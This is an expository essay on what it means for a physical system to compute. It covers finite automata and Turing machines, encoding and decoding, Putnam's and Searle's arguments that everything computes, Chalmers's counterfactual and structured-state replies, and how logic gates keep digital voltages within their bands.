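# Computational Capacity and Computational Use in Physical Systems

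## What it means to say that a physical system computes

Physical computation occurs when a material thing carries out a computation. The thing may be a silicon chip, a set of gears or, if some biologists are right, a living cell. Mathematicians define computations without mentioning any material, so physical computation depends on a relation between an abstract procedure and a piece of matter. Philosophers call this relation implementation.

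A pocket calculator that is switched on shows 12 after someone presses 7, +, 5 and =. When it is switched off, it can still serve as a paperweight, as a stone can. Most people would say that the calculator computes in the first case and could compute in the second, and that the stone neither computes nor could. This judgment is harder to justify than to make, because both objects pass from one physical state to another under the same laws. *Computation in Physical Systems*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes five rival families of answers to the question of what the stone lacks.

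### From a table to a Turing machine

An abstract computation turns input symbols into output symbols by fixed rules. The simplest kind is a lookup table. A table for adding two single digits has a hundred entries, one for each pair, and the entry in row 7, column 5 is 12. This method needs no memory for intermediate results because it takes only one step. It can't add 17 and 5, because the table has no entry for that pair.

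A small table is enough to find the remainder that any whole number leaves on division by 7, even though no table can list every whole number. The method reads the number digit by digit from the left and keeps only the remainder so far, *r*. When it reads the next digit *d*, the number so far becomes ten times what it was, plus *d*, so the new remainder is the remainder of 10*r* + *d*. For 365, the 3 gives 3; the 6 makes 36, which leaves 1; and the 5 makes 15, which leaves 1 again. There are seven possible remainders and ten digits, so a table of seventy entries handles numbers of any length. This is a finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed number of states, rules for moving between them, and no other memory.

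A finite automaton cannot do some simple tasks, such as checking whether brackets balance. They balance in (()()) but not in (() or in )(. Suppose an automaton with 100 states could do this. There are 101 strings of 0 to 100 opening brackets, so at least two of them, say those with 40 and 63 brackets, must leave the automaton in the same state. If 40 closing brackets are then added to each, the automaton must give the same answer for both, even though only the first string balances. The same argument applies to any fixed number of states.

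What the automaton lacks is somewhere to keep a record that grows with the problem. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, supplied it by modelling a machine on a person calculating on paper. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal conditions and a tape of squares, each of which can hold one symbol. At any moment it scans a single square. Its condition and the scanned symbol together determine what it does next: write or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, change condition. To check brackets, it moves right to the first closing bracket and crosses it out, moves left to the nearest opening bracket still standing and crosses that out, and starts again. If a closing bracket has no partner, or an opening bracket remains at the end, the string does not balance. A handful of rules covers strings of every length, provided the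 tape never runs out. (Brackets alone need less than this, since a single counter with no upper limit would do.)

Turing then observed that the rules of any such machine can be written on a tape. His machine for printing 0 and 1 alternately forever has four conditions, and his code turns its table of rules into a single 47-digit number. He also described one fixed machine that, given the coded rules of any other machine, prints whatever that machine would print. A machine with this property is called universal, or Turing-complete. With the right input and enough memory, it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. Most functions from strings of symbols to strings of symbols still cannot be computed by any Turing machine, because all the possible tables of rules can be put in a list, while the functions are too numerous to list.

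### Finite memory and digital states

Nobody has built a full Turing machine, and nobody will. Rapaport (2018), in *What Is a Computer?*, quotes the logician Stephen Kleene on the two ways a Turing machine differs from a real one: it never makes an error, and it never runs out of tape. A device with one kilobyte of memory has 8,192 two-way switches, which can be set in 2<sup>8192</sup> ways, a finite number with 2,467 digits. Strictly, then, the device is a finite-state automaton, and if it receives brackets one at a time, it must fail to match them at some depth of nesting.

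Rapaport does not think the shortage of tape is very serious in most cases. A computation that finishes uses only finitely many squares, and an owner can usually buy more. One exception is a method for playing perfect chess that would need more squares than the universe could hold. A real machine can still be called universal in a definite sense if more memory is all it would need to run any program. A laptop meets this condition, but a four-function calculator does not, because more memory would let it handle longer numbers without giving it any new operations.

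Turing's machine is also digital. It has a finite set of distinct state types, and small physical differences within a type do not affect what happens next. A slide rule is analog: the position of the slide represents a number, and any shift changes the answer. Voltages inside a calculator also vary continuously, but its circuits respond the same way to every voltage within a high band, and likewise within a low band, with a margin between the bands to absorb noise. Small errors therefore do not accumulate over a long calculation as they can in an analog device. Analog machines also compute, and engineers once relied on them to solve differential equations, but Turing's theory was not designed to describe them.

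Digital states cannot just be labels that an onlooker sticks on. The physics has to respect them. Dehghani (2026), in *Autonomous Physical Computation*, puts the condition as an equation. Let *F* carry a physical state *x* to the next physical state, let Π sort physical states into abstract ones, and let *G* be the abstract rule. The system implements *G* when

Π(*F*(*x*)) = *G*(Π(*x*))

for every *x* in the relevant range. Let the device run and then read it, or read it first and apply the rule on paper, and the result must be the same. Imagine a wheel that stands for the remainder automaton. Two slightly different positions both count as "remainder 3", but when the digit 6 arrives, one goes on to remainder 1 and the other to remainder 2. The reading "remainder 3" has then left out something on which the wheel's motion depends, and the wheel does not implement the automaton. Dehghani also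 requires clear physical separation between the state types and transitions that survive noise.

### Encoding and decoding

The sorting rule Π is a decoding, which turns a physical state into an abstract one. An encoding turns an abstract input into a physical starting state. *When does a physical system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of six friends who split a £50 restaurant bill. One of them restates the problem as 50 ÷ 6 and encodes it by pressing keys on a calculator. The calculator's circuits change state, and the friend decodes the answer by reading the lit segments of the display as numerals.

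These rules can be chosen in different ways. A switch that is up can stand for 0 and a switch that is down for 1, or the reverse, and neither is more correct. But Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, point out that a different decoding can turn the same physical process into a different computation. A universal system can count as performing infinitely many computations, because holding the program part of its input fixed makes it a machine for that one program, and there are infinitely many programs.

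A badly chosen encoding can also perform the whole computation itself. Suppose someone "encodes" 2 + 3 on the stone by working out the sum and chalking a 5 on it, then "decodes" the result by reading the chalk. The answer is right, but the stone only stored it. Wolpert and Korbel remark that researchers nearly always forbid such encodings but hardly ever say so. They limit how much computation the encoding and decoding may themselves require. The essay *Turing-Complete vs Turing-Universal* contains a more extreme case, the argument that the digits of π are Turing-complete because one can search them for any answer one wants, where the search does the computing. There is no settled limit on how much translation is acceptable, and proofs that some natural process is universal can depend on that limit.

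A calculator's designers choose its decoding before they build it, so nobody has to guess at it later. Wolpert and Korbel call such devices constructed computers. They call cells, brains and insect colonies non-constructed, because these have no blueprint and an investigator has to infer a decoding or impose one. The distinction is less clear in some cases, such as when an engineer alters a natural turbulent flow so that it carries out a chosen computation. The flow is then strictly a constructed computer, even though most of it already existed.

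Many decodings may fit the same behaviour of a non-constructed computer, and Wolpert and Korbel concede that asking for "the" computation among them is an ill-posed question. Horsman and colleagues offer a partial test, which requires the encoding and decoding to be fixed in advance and then to give correct results for untried inputs. A pairing that someone can draw up only after seeing the final state fails this test because it predicts nothing. Without some such restriction, there is an argument that any object, including the stone, computes anything one likes.

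### Four claims

"This system computes" can therefore mean several things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another. The four terms below are working distinctions, not standard vocabulary. Each applies to a system together with a particular computation, here the addition of two numbers.

*Description* means that some pairing exists between the system's physical states and the states of the computation. *Capacity* means that someone could prepare and read the system so that it carries out the computation. *Performance* means that the system carries out the computation under its ordinary conditions. *Use* means that the system performs the computation and that its own later behaviour, or a user, depends on the result.

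| | Description | Capacity | Performance | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone on the letters | Yes, under some pairing | No | No | No |
| Calculator as a paperweight | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Calculator in a bag, with a book pressing its keys | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Calculator at a shop till | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Capacity requires more than description. A description may fit only a single run after it has happened, whereas a calculator with the capacity to add would give the right total even for pairs of numbers that nobody has ever entered. The definition of capacity must also limit what counts as preparation. Supplying power, setting switches and choosing a starting state count, but remanufacture does not. A factory could make a chip from the silicon in a quartz pebble, but the capacity would belong to the chip, and the pebble would no longer exist. The line between preparation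 and remanufacture is not sharp.

Performance is a stronger claim than capacity, because a system may be able to compute only from a starting state, or at a precision, that its ordinary surroundings never provide. A proof or a laboratory demonstration can establish capacity, but establishing performance requires finding out what the system does when nobody has arranged it for the purpose. Use also requires that something else depend on the result, which can be tested by altering the result and seeing whether anything else changes. A wrong total on the till calculator changes what the customer pays, while a wrong total on the calculator in the bag has no effect.

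Horsman and colleagues would not accept the third row of the table. On their account, nothing computes unless some entity encodes and decodes, so the calculator in the bag is only undergoing physical change. They compare this to Egyptian hieroglyphs, which were only potentially a communication during the centuries when no one could read them. They worry that if computation doesn't require a user, every physical process will count as computation. The worry has some force, because even under restrictions like Dehghani's equation, very simple computations may be going on almost everywhere. But in a living cell, whether a process runs and whether anything depends on its outcome are separate questions that need different experiments, and using one word for both would obscure a negative answer to either.

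The user can be a device rather than a person. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a strip of two metals bends as the room cools, closes a contact and turns on the heater. In *When does a control system compute?*, Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2026) treat the heating equipment as the thermostat's user, standing in for the engineer who designed both. They conclude that all control systems compute, even the centrifugal governor, a pair of spinning balls that regulates a steam engine and that other writers had cited as an example of control without computation. This conclusion is generous because it credits the strip with working out the difference between two temperatures. A critic can reply that the strip merely bends, though the heater depends on the contact under either description.

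A system can also depend on its own results. Dehghani reserves "autonomous" for systems in which an internal state, read by another part of the same system, selects the next operation. A droplet bouncing on a vibrating bath of liquid comes close to meeting this definition. Its impacts leave waves that store its recent path, and the slope of those waves steers it. In an experiment by Perrard, Fort and Couder, such a droplet retraced its path and erased the stored waves as it went, but only after the experimenters shifted the timing of its bounce. Because nothing inside the system selected that shift, Dehghani classes the droplet as a machine with memory, not an autonomous computer.

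### Computing and being simulated

Meteorologists run programs that track the atmosphere's pressure, wind and moisture hour by hour. The computer running such a program is computing, but it does not follow that the atmosphere is computing too. As Horsman and colleagues explain in their 2013 paper, the program works on a model of the weather, and that model is the only connection between the machine and the weather.

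The difference shows in how people respond to errors. When a forecast fails, meteorologists correct the model, but when a calculator shows 5 for 2 + 2, its owner blames the calculator. Nothing the atmosphere does would count as a miscalculation. Many models can also fit the same atmosphere. One program may divide the air into cells ten kilometres across and another into cells of twenty-five, with different time steps and rules, and both may forecast well. Anyone who infers the computation from the model has to say that the atmosphere is running both programs at once, along with every other program that fits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same objection using galaxies and brains as examples.

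Moving air can be a computer. Aircraft designers put a scale model in a wind tunnel to predict how an aeroplane will behave before it is built. They encode the problem in the size of the model and the speed of the air, then decode the forces they measure into predictions about the full-size aeroplane. Wind outdoors obeys the same physical laws, but nobody has encoded a problem in it.

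## A rock, and the argument that everything computes

A rock lying in the morning sun warms from 10 degrees to 11, then to 12, then to 13, passing through four states, *s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub>, *s*<sub>3</sub> and *s*<sub>4</sub>. An automaton with two states and no input runs through the sequence A, B, A, B. Anyone can map the rock's states onto the automaton's by counting *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>3</sub> as A, and *s*<sub>2</sub> and *s*<sub>4</sub> as B. Under this mapping, the rock has passed through the automaton's states in the right order.

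Pancomputationalism is the philosophical view that every physical system computes. In its limited form, each system performs at least one computation. In its unlimited form, each performs every computation, or at least a vast range of them. If the unlimited form were true, the claim that a brain or a cell computes would be uninformative. The best-known argument for the unlimited form generalizes the pairing above.

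### Putnam's theorem

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the argument in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988). His theorem is that every ordinary open system, meaning one exposed to outside influences, implements every finite-state automaton that takes no input. Chalmers (1996) sets out the proof in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* before attacking it.

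Putnam considered an object from 12:00 to 12:07. He let *s*<sub>1</sub> stand for all the total physical states that the object passes through in the first minute, *s*<sub>2</sub> for those in the second, and so on. A total state specifies the object's physical makeup in perfect detail, so the temperatures above are only a simplification. To get the sequence ABABABA, he grouped *s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>3</sub>, *s*<sub>5</sub> and *s*<sub>7</sub> as A and the other three as B.

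The proof needs one assumption about physics, that the object is never in exactly the same total state twice. If the rock were in exactly the same state at noon and at 12:01, that state would have to count as both A and B. Putnam defended the assumption by pointing out that radiation from natural clocks reaches every ordinary object and keeps changing it. Chalmers grants the assumption for the sake of argument.

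The method works for any automaton without input, because its rules and starting state fix the whole sequence of states in advance. Someone can write that sequence down and then label the rock's states to match. For a traffic light that cycles through red, green and amber, *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>4</sub> count as red, *s*<sub>2</sub> as green and *s*<sub>3</sub> as amber. A longer program only requires dividing the time into shorter intervals.

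Putnam accepted that he could not extend the result to automata with inputs and outputs, since a rock does not take in numbers and output their sum. He argued for the weaker claim that any object with the right input and output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour, whatever happens inside the object. He was arguing against the theory that having a mind consists in running the right computation. If a rock runs every inputless automaton, anyone who thinks that running some such automaton is enough for a mind has to accept that the rock has a mind.

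### Searle's wall

John Searle made a similar claim about the wall behind him in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), a presidential address to the American Philosophical Association. He said the wall was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same formal structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that a brain runs. Searle gave no construction comparable to Putnam's.

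Searle concluded that computational states in general "are not discovered within the physics, they are assigned to the physics." A heart pumps blood whether or not anyone thinks of it as a pump, because pumping is a physical effect. But in Searle's view, a voltage or a cog is a 1 only if somebody treats it that way. He compared computers with chairs. An explorer might find a natural object shaped like a chair, but nothing functions as a chair until someone sits on it or regards it as a seat.

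Searle separated the claim that a wall runs WordStar from the claim that computation depends on an observer. He thought that a tighter definition of computation, one that mentioned causal relations between program states, could probably rule out the first claim but would not affect the second, which he considered deeper. Most replies to Putnam address only the first.

### States and inputs that never occurred

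Chalmers's main objection concerns the "if" in an automaton's rules, which have the form "if in state A, go to state B." Putnam's rock satisfies such a rule in the sense that each time it was in a state labelled A, a state labelled B came next. Chalmers argues that to implement the rule, a system must be such that if it *were* in any A state, however it got there, it *would* go on to a B state.

The warming rock fails this demand even on the steps it actually took. If a cloud had covered the sun at the second step, the rock might have stayed at 11 degrees, and B would have followed B. To show that each state causes the next, Putnam argued that a being who knew all the mathematics and laws of nature could work out the later state from the earlier one. But he also allowed this being to know what the surroundings would do in the meantime. Chalmers objects that this information, which nearly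 gives the being the answer, is not part of the rock's state.

The rock also fails to implement the automaton because Putnam's labels cover only the states that one run visits, a list Chalmers calls a trace. Suppose the automaton's table contains two more rules, "if in C, go to D" and "if in D, go to C", which play no part in a run that starts in A. Putnam's labels assign no physical state to C or D. A system implements an automaton only if, like a pocket calculator, it has a physical state for every state of the automaton, and each would lead to the right successor.

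Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defended the weaker result that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton as it executes a program, and he still thought this was enough for Putnam's purpose. A related worry, which Chalmers credits to Tim Maudlin, supports this approach. If someone blocks a connection in an idle part of a system, some statements about what the system would have done become false, yet it is hard to believe that any experience the system was having would change. That may be a serious difficulty for computational theories of consciousness, but it is less of one for an account of computation, since a calculator with a broken 7 key has lost part of its ability to add even when nobody needs a 7.

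### A rock with a clock and a dial

Chalmers then shows that a rock can meet his own objection if it contains a clock and a dial. A clock is any part that reliably goes through a series of different states whatever its surroundings do. Radioactive decay might supply one. A dial is a part with many possible positions that stays in whichever position it is put. Scratches on the surface would serve as one.

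The rock's state is now a pair, a clock reading and a dial position. Take the automaton that alternates between A and B if it starts in either, and between C and D if it starts in either of those. Its states can go to the pairs like this:

| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | C | D |

Every rule now holds in the strong sense. If the rock were in a C state, for example with the dial at 2 and the clock at 3, the clock would advance to 4 and put the rock in a D state. Clouds would not change this. The last column needs a successor, so Chalmers assumes a clock that never runs out of new states. With enough dial positions, the method covers every automaton without input, and Putnam's theorem still holds for any object that contains a clock and a dial.

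Chalmers concludes that inputless automata are too simple to matter much. Each state has exactly one successor, so the machine consists of a few sequences of states that eventually loop. Computer scientists seldom use such machines, and nobody should expect one to capture what a mind does.

A clock cannot implement an automaton whose next state depends on its input. In the automaton that finds remainders on division by 7, for example, the state "remainder 3" leads to remainder 1 if the next digit is 6 and to remainder 0 if it is 5. A clock moves to the same reading whichever digit arrives, and that reading cannot stand for both remainders.

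Even so, something almost as simple as a clock can follow the branches. Chalmers calls it an input memory, a part that goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. Imagine a roll of paper on which a printer records each digit as it arrives. A roll showing 3 is labeled "remainder 3", and rolls showing 36 or 365 are labeled "remainder 1". Every sequence of digits has its own state, so the labels never conflict, and each new digit leads to a state with the right label. By the definition so far, the roll implements the remainder automaton, although it only stores the digits.

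Chalmers gives the example of a device that prints 0 for every input. If the device also has an input memory and a dial, it implements a second machine that tests whether each input number is prime and then prints 0 either way. He calls this result counterintuitive but accepts it for automata of this kind.

### Structured states

Chalmers's remedy is to give states parts. In the automata discussed so far, a state is a label with no internal structure. A real computer's state consists of many values in memory, and how each value changes depends on some of the others. He therefore defines a combinatorial state automaton, whose state is a list of components, with a rule for how each component changes. A physical system implements it only if each component corresponds to a distinct region of the system and the regions affect one another as the rules specify.

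An example with two lamps shows how much this adds. Suppose that at each step lamp 1 copies lamp 2, while lamp 2 stays as it is. To show that a rock implements this automaton, one has to find two separate regions in it, one for each lamp, such that the next state of region 1 always matches the present state of region 2. This has to hold for all four combinations of on and off. With 50 lamps there are about 10<sup>15</sup> combinations. Being free to choose the labels no longer helps much, because one region's label cannot depend on what another region is doing.

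Chalmers tries to satisfy his own definition trivially by giving each component a separate input memory. This fails because a component that records only its own history cannot respond to its neighbours. The method works only if every component records the full state of every other component at every step. A system with three components would then triple in size at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> times its original size. No such object could exist in practice, though Chalmers is troubled that his definition would count it as an implementation if it did. He suggests also requiring that one uniform mechanism underlie each rule, but he leaves the details open.

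Chalmers also suspects the definition is too strict in one respect. Ordinary computers may store a single value in different places at different times, so requiring one fixed region per component seems to exclude them. He thinks a looser condition could accommodate these machines, but he still needs some condition of this sort. If a component's value could depend on the state of the whole system, the parts would no longer be independent and the roll of paper would qualify again.

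### The cost of translation

Another reply keeps the definition of a state but asks what does the computing. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson applies it to a waterfall that plays chess. He first explains why a waterfall might seem able to do so. Suppose the water can start in three states, each leading to a different final state, and someone wants it to compute the rule that takes 1 to 3, 2 to 1 and 3 to 2. They need only label the starting states 1, 2 and 3 and the corresponding final states 3, 1 and 2. Niagara Falls has an enormous number of possible states, so with suitable labels its starting states could stand for chess positions and its final states for good moves in response.

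Aaronson then imagines a player who uses the waterfall by turning the board position into a starting state of the water, waiting, and turning the final state back into a move. The player needs a procedure for finding the right labels, which the falling water does not help to find. Aaronson thinks it overwhelmingly likely that any such procedure would solve the chess problem itself. He conjectures that for any chess program that uses the waterfall, there is an equally good one that needs similar time and memory but doesn't use the waterfall.

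If the conjecture is true, the waterfall contributes nothing to the chess, whatever an observer takes its states to mean. Aaronson has not proved the conjecture, and says that certainty would require detailed knowledge of the physics of waterfalls. He also considers the objection that assuming "reasonable" labels already assumes his conclusion. He answers that every computational problem presupposes some way of writing down its inputs. Finding the prime factors of a number is trivial if the number is already written as a product of primes, but nobody would call that a solution to the factoring problem.

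Wolpert and Korbel build a limit of this kind into a general definition. They say that a physical system emulates an abstract machine when

*f*(*t*, *t*′, φ(*y*)) ⊆ φ(*g*(*t*, *t*′, *y*))

for every abstract state *y* and all times *t* and *t*′. Take a traffic light controller, and let *y* be "red" at time *t*. The function *g* is the machine's rule, which gives the abstract state at the later time *t*′, say "green". The encoding φ assigns to each abstract state a set of physical states, so φ(red) contains every pattern of voltages that counts as red, and no pattern belongs to two sets. The function *f* is the physical evolution from *t* to *t*′. The symbol ⊆ means "lies within". In words, if the controller starts in any of the patterns that count as red, physics must carry it to one of the patterns that count as green.

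The condition covers every abstract state, including those that never occur on a given run, as Chalmers wanted. But it allows φ(*y*) to be any scattered collection of physical states, and the rock with a clock and a dial satisfies it. To rule out such cases, Wolpert and Korbel require encoding and decoding to take at most polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A procedure that takes *n*<sup>2</sup> steps for an input of length *n* meets this limit, since doubling the input only quadruples the work. The limit excludes a procedure that takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, which soon becomes impractical because each extra symbol doubles the work. The limit also has a practical justification, since nobody could set up or read a system whose encoding or decoding took that long.

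This bound is too loose for easy tasks, though. Decoding the roll of paper means dividing the recorded number by 7, which takes a number of steps proportional to the number of digits. That is well within polynomial time, so the roll still counts as a machine for finding remainders under this bound.

Complexity theorists face the same difficulty when they try to identify the hardest problems among those solvable in polynomial time. A problem counts as hardest in a class if every other problem in the class can be translated into it. But a translator allowed polynomial time could solve the original problem and pass on the answer, so almost every problem in the class would count as hardest. Theorists therefore use a weaker translator. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) applies the same idea to the waterfall, arguing that the supposed equivalence with chess has little substance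 unless someone can demonstrate it in a model of computation that cannot solve either problem. The roll of paper fails this stricter test, at least if the decoder may look at only a few digits, because the remainder depends on all of them.

Wolpert and Korbel point out that when the machine being emulated is more powerful than polynomial time, requiring the encoding to be weaker than the machine may seem arbitrary. They suggest that the encoding could then be as powerful as the machine, provided that converting between the two takes only polynomial time. This seems to undo the bound, since an encoder that powerful could do the task alone. The same problem arises for Rule 110, a cellular automaton whose claim to universality depends on an elaborate starting pattern.

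### What the replies leave standing

None of these conditions implies that a system performs only one computation. Chalmers says that every system implements a one-state automaton, most systems implement some two-state automata, and complex systems implement many automata. Observers can choose which of these automata to talk about, but whether the system implements a given automaton is a matter of fact. Chalmers accepts this position, which is called limited pancomputationalism.

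In a short post, *Does Every Physical System Compute?*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini objects to the limited view that every physical system performs some computation. He complains that it makes rocks, chairs and livers compute in the same sense as digital computers, and asks why nobody has ever shown a rock performing a non-trivial computation in a useful way. His own account restricts computation to mechanisms that have computing as one of their functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a defender of the limited view can reply that a system's behavior is explained by *which* computation it performs. A rock and a laptop would both compute, and the difference between their computations would account for the difference between them. That seems a fair answer, though it concedes that saying a system computes tells us almost nothing about it.

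Paul Schweizer, a philosopher at Edinburgh, instead defends the liberal view that Putnam and Searle started from. In *Computation in Physical Systems: a Normative Mapping Account* (2019), he argues that any mapping is enough for a system to count as computing, and that none of the proposed restrictions separates real computations from false ones.

Schweizer challenges the causal condition with the example of a person who carries out a Turing machine's instructions in pencil, sketching the tape after each step. The machine adds one to a number written as a row of 1s, so it turns 11 into 111. The page shows a correct computation even though no sketch causes the next. He answers the demand about inputs that did not occur by pointing out that no physical device handles them all. A six-digit calculator, for example, cannot add a million to a million. If it still counts as an adder, he asks, how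 many untried inputs must a device handle, and why that number? He also cites later work by Bishop that extends Putnam's construction to any finite set of alternative inputs chosen in advance.

His third argument is about mistakes. Suppose a device adds correctly on 50,000 test inputs but gives wrong sums on larger ones because of a mechanical fault. It may be an adder that makes errors, or it may be flawlessly computing a slightly different function. Physics can't determine which, because the device follows the laws of nature on both readings and the standard that makes an output wrong comes from people.

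The argument about mistakes is the strongest of the three. The pencil example is less convincing, because the page is only part of the system. The person reads each sketch before drawing the next, and a different sketch would have led to a different next one. Chalmers makes this point about a similar case, a person who runs a program by hand with marks on paper. In the calculator example, there may be no sharp line between enough untried inputs and too few, but a six-digit adder handles a trillion pairs of numbers under one simple decoding that its makers fixed beforehand. Putnam's rock handles one run, under a decoding someone built to fit it. Bishop's extension raises the number of runs, but the interpreter still has to work out every answer first.

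Schweizer does not deny this difference. He says that a computer, unlike a stone, lets people discover answers they did not already have, and he treats this as a fact about usefulness. But whether a device would answer untried questions correctly, under a decoding fixed in advance, does not depend on anyone's interests. That is a matter of the device's capacity, and much of the remaining dispute is over whether a description without such capacity counts as computation. Piccinini, replying to a reader of the post, said that his account also requires a computation to be usable. For him, however, usefulness can consist in contributing to an organism's goals, so a brain could qualify without an outside interpreter.

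### Robust mappings

*The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024), a book by Neal Anderson and Piccinini, is the most detailed recent attempt to tighten the definition. They summarise it for a symposium of critics in *Introductory remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they set three conditions. Parts of the physical system must have states that correspond to every value of every variable in the computation. The physical transitions must match the abstract ones. Each physical state must also be exactly as informative about the course of the computation as the abstract state it stands for.

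The rock fails the last condition because its physical state gives more information about the computation than the abstract state does. Someone who learns only that the two-state automaton is in A cannot tell whether it is at the first step or the third, but someone who learns that the rock is at 12 degrees can tell that it is at the third. The mapping is therefore not robust, and the rock does not implement the automaton. The same reasoning appears to exclude the clock, because its reading shows the time, and the roll of paper, because it shows every digit and not just the remainder. In a well-made logic circuit, by contrast, the exact voltage within the high band gives no more information about the computation than the fact that it is high. Anderson and Piccinini argue that their conditions include what was right in the earlier replies, such as the requirement that transitions hold for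 cases that did not occur.

Williams (2024), in *It takes two to make a view go right*, praises the account's treatment of the physics but doubts that it unifies artificial and biological computation as the book promises. On her reading, the book uses robust mappings to explain computation in artefacts, then turns to Piccinini's older, function-based account for living things. In *Mapping robustly, mechanisms out*, Marcin Miłkowski, who favours an account based on mechanisms, questions the special role the book gives to properties that do not depend on any particular material. Both criticisms matter for cells and brains, where nobody has a circuit diagram showing which physical states to group together.

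Zenil (2013), in *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test*, drops the mapping altogether and proposes that a system computes to the degree that someone can program it. The test is to start the system in many different conditions, record how it evolves, and estimate the complexity of each record with a compression program. If the complexity varies with the starting condition, the system is responding to what it was given. A rock would presumably score very low. The measure does not require knowledge of the system's basic states, but it indicates only how responsive the system is, not which computation, if any, it performs.

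An ordinary rock can still store a little information. If a farmer turns a stone on a gatepost face down whenever the gate is locked, the stone stores one of two values, and a neighbour can rely on it by checking it before setting out. The encoding takes no effort to apply, was fixed beforehand, and works for both values. So the stone has the capacity to serve as a two-state memory, and the farmer and neighbour use it as one. WordStar needs many thousands of such values that affect one another by definite rules, and nobody has found such a system in a rock or a wall.

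## A logic gate and a microprocessor

Unlike the rock, a microprocessor has thousands of binary values that change one another by definite rules. The values are voltages, and logic gates carry out the rules. A gate is a small circuit that takes one or more binary inputs and gives one binary output. An AND gate gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. An OR gate gives 1 if at least one input is 1. An XOR gate, short for "exclusive or", gives 1 only if its inputs differ.

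Two gates can add a pair of one-digit binary numbers. The XOR gate supplies the right-hand digit and the AND gate supplies the carry, so 1 + 1 gives 0 with a carry of 1, making 10, which is two in binary. A slightly larger circuit also accepts a carry from the column to its right, and eight of these in a row add two eight-digit numbers. Gates whose outputs loop back to their own inputs hold a value and serve as memory. In a processor, another group of gates takes a stored pattern of digits, called an instruction, and switches on the circuit it stands for. Changing the stored instructions changes the computation without changing the wiring. This makes the machine programmable, and universal if it has enough memory.

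### Why the voltages do not drift

A logic gate's output is never exactly 0 or 5 volts, so digital circuits use a range of voltages for each bit value. In TTL (transistor-transistor logic), a long-standing standard for 5-volt circuits, a gate outputs at most 0.4 V for a 0 and at least 2.4 V for a 1. The next gate treats any input up to 0.8 V as 0 and any input of 2.0 V or more as 1. Interference along the wire can therefore raise a 0 or lower a 1 by up to 0.4 V without changing the bit received. Engineers call this tolerance the noise margin.

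The margin is useful largely because each gate removes noise instead of passing it on to the next. An inverter, for example, is a gate that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. If a 0 arrives at 0.75 V, close to the upper edge of its band, the inverter still puts out at least 2.4 V, and a second inverter turns that into 0.4 V or less, a cleaner 0 than the original.

Restoring a signal takes amplification. As an inverter's input rises from 0.8 V to 2.0 V, its output must fall from at least 2.4 V to at most 0.4 V. A 1.2 V change at the input therefore changes the output by at least 2 V, so the gate magnifies differences in the gap between the bands by an average of five thirds or more. Within the bands, it reduces them. A network of wires and resistors cannot magnify a voltage difference, which is one reason every gate needs a power supply.

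Long computations depend on this restoration. Suppose that each step disturbs a voltage by a random amount, typically 0.05 V. Without restoration, the disturbances add up from step to step. They partly cancel, so the typical total grows only with the square root of the number of steps, but after 64 steps it reaches 0.4 V, the whole margin. With restoration, every step starts from a clean signal, and an error occurs only if a single disturbance exceeds 0.4 V, eight times the typical size. If the disturbances follow a bell curve, a gate that switches a million times a second would make an error about once in fifty years.

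Materials without restoration need greater precision to compensate. Horsman, Stepney and Kendon, in *When does an unconventional substrate compute?*, warn that a physical theory good enough for its original purpose may not be good enough for computing, because errors propagate over many successive physical steps. They add that engineers understand ordinary digital hardware well enough to enlarge it and run new programs on it with confidence, but the available theories of many chemical and biological materials hold only at small laboratory scales.

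A circuit is digital only while its design keeps voltages out of the gap between the bands for 0 and 1, since physics allows voltages there. The hobbyist behind the website Big Mess o' Wires traced a fault in a home-built computer called Nibbler to such a voltage, which travelled from the output of an arithmetic chip back to the input and sustained itself. The same physical laws applied during the fault as before it, but the stray voltage was neither a 0 nor a 1. Adding a chip that broke the loop fixed the fault, and the builder later found a fix that needed no extra hardware.

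### AND or OR?

Even when a gate's signals are clean, which computation it performs depends on which voltage stands for 1. Suppose a gate gives a high voltage only when both inputs are high. If high stands for 1, this is an AND gate. If high stands for 0, the same gate gives 0 only when both inputs are 0, so it is an OR gate. Piccinini thinks this is harmless. *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* (Fresco, Artiga and Wolf, 2024) quotes his remark that relabelling the states is "a purely observer-dependent maneuver", which leaves the system's workings unchanged.

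The philosopher Oron Shagrir devised a harder case, in which two people can disagree without swapping any labels. His imaginary device has two inputs and one output. The output is above 5 V if both inputs are, below 2.5 V if both inputs are, and in between otherwise. Fresco and colleagues give a version with three bands, low (1–2 V), medium (3–4 V) and high (5–6 V), and connect the output to a robot arm. A low output leaves the arm below 45 degrees, a medium one raises it to between 45 and 90, and a high one raises it past 90.

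| | Second input low | Second input medium | Second input high |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| First input medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| First input high | Medium | Medium | High |

If medium and high voltages both count as 1, the device is an OR gate, because the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0. If medium and low voltages both count as 0, it is an AND gate, because the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. Under both groupings, low voltages mean 0 and high voltages mean 1. Both also satisfy Dehghani's equation, since exchanging one input voltage for another in the same group never moves the output into a different group. The restrictions that ruled out Putnam's rock therefore don't determine whether the device is an OR gate or an AND gate.
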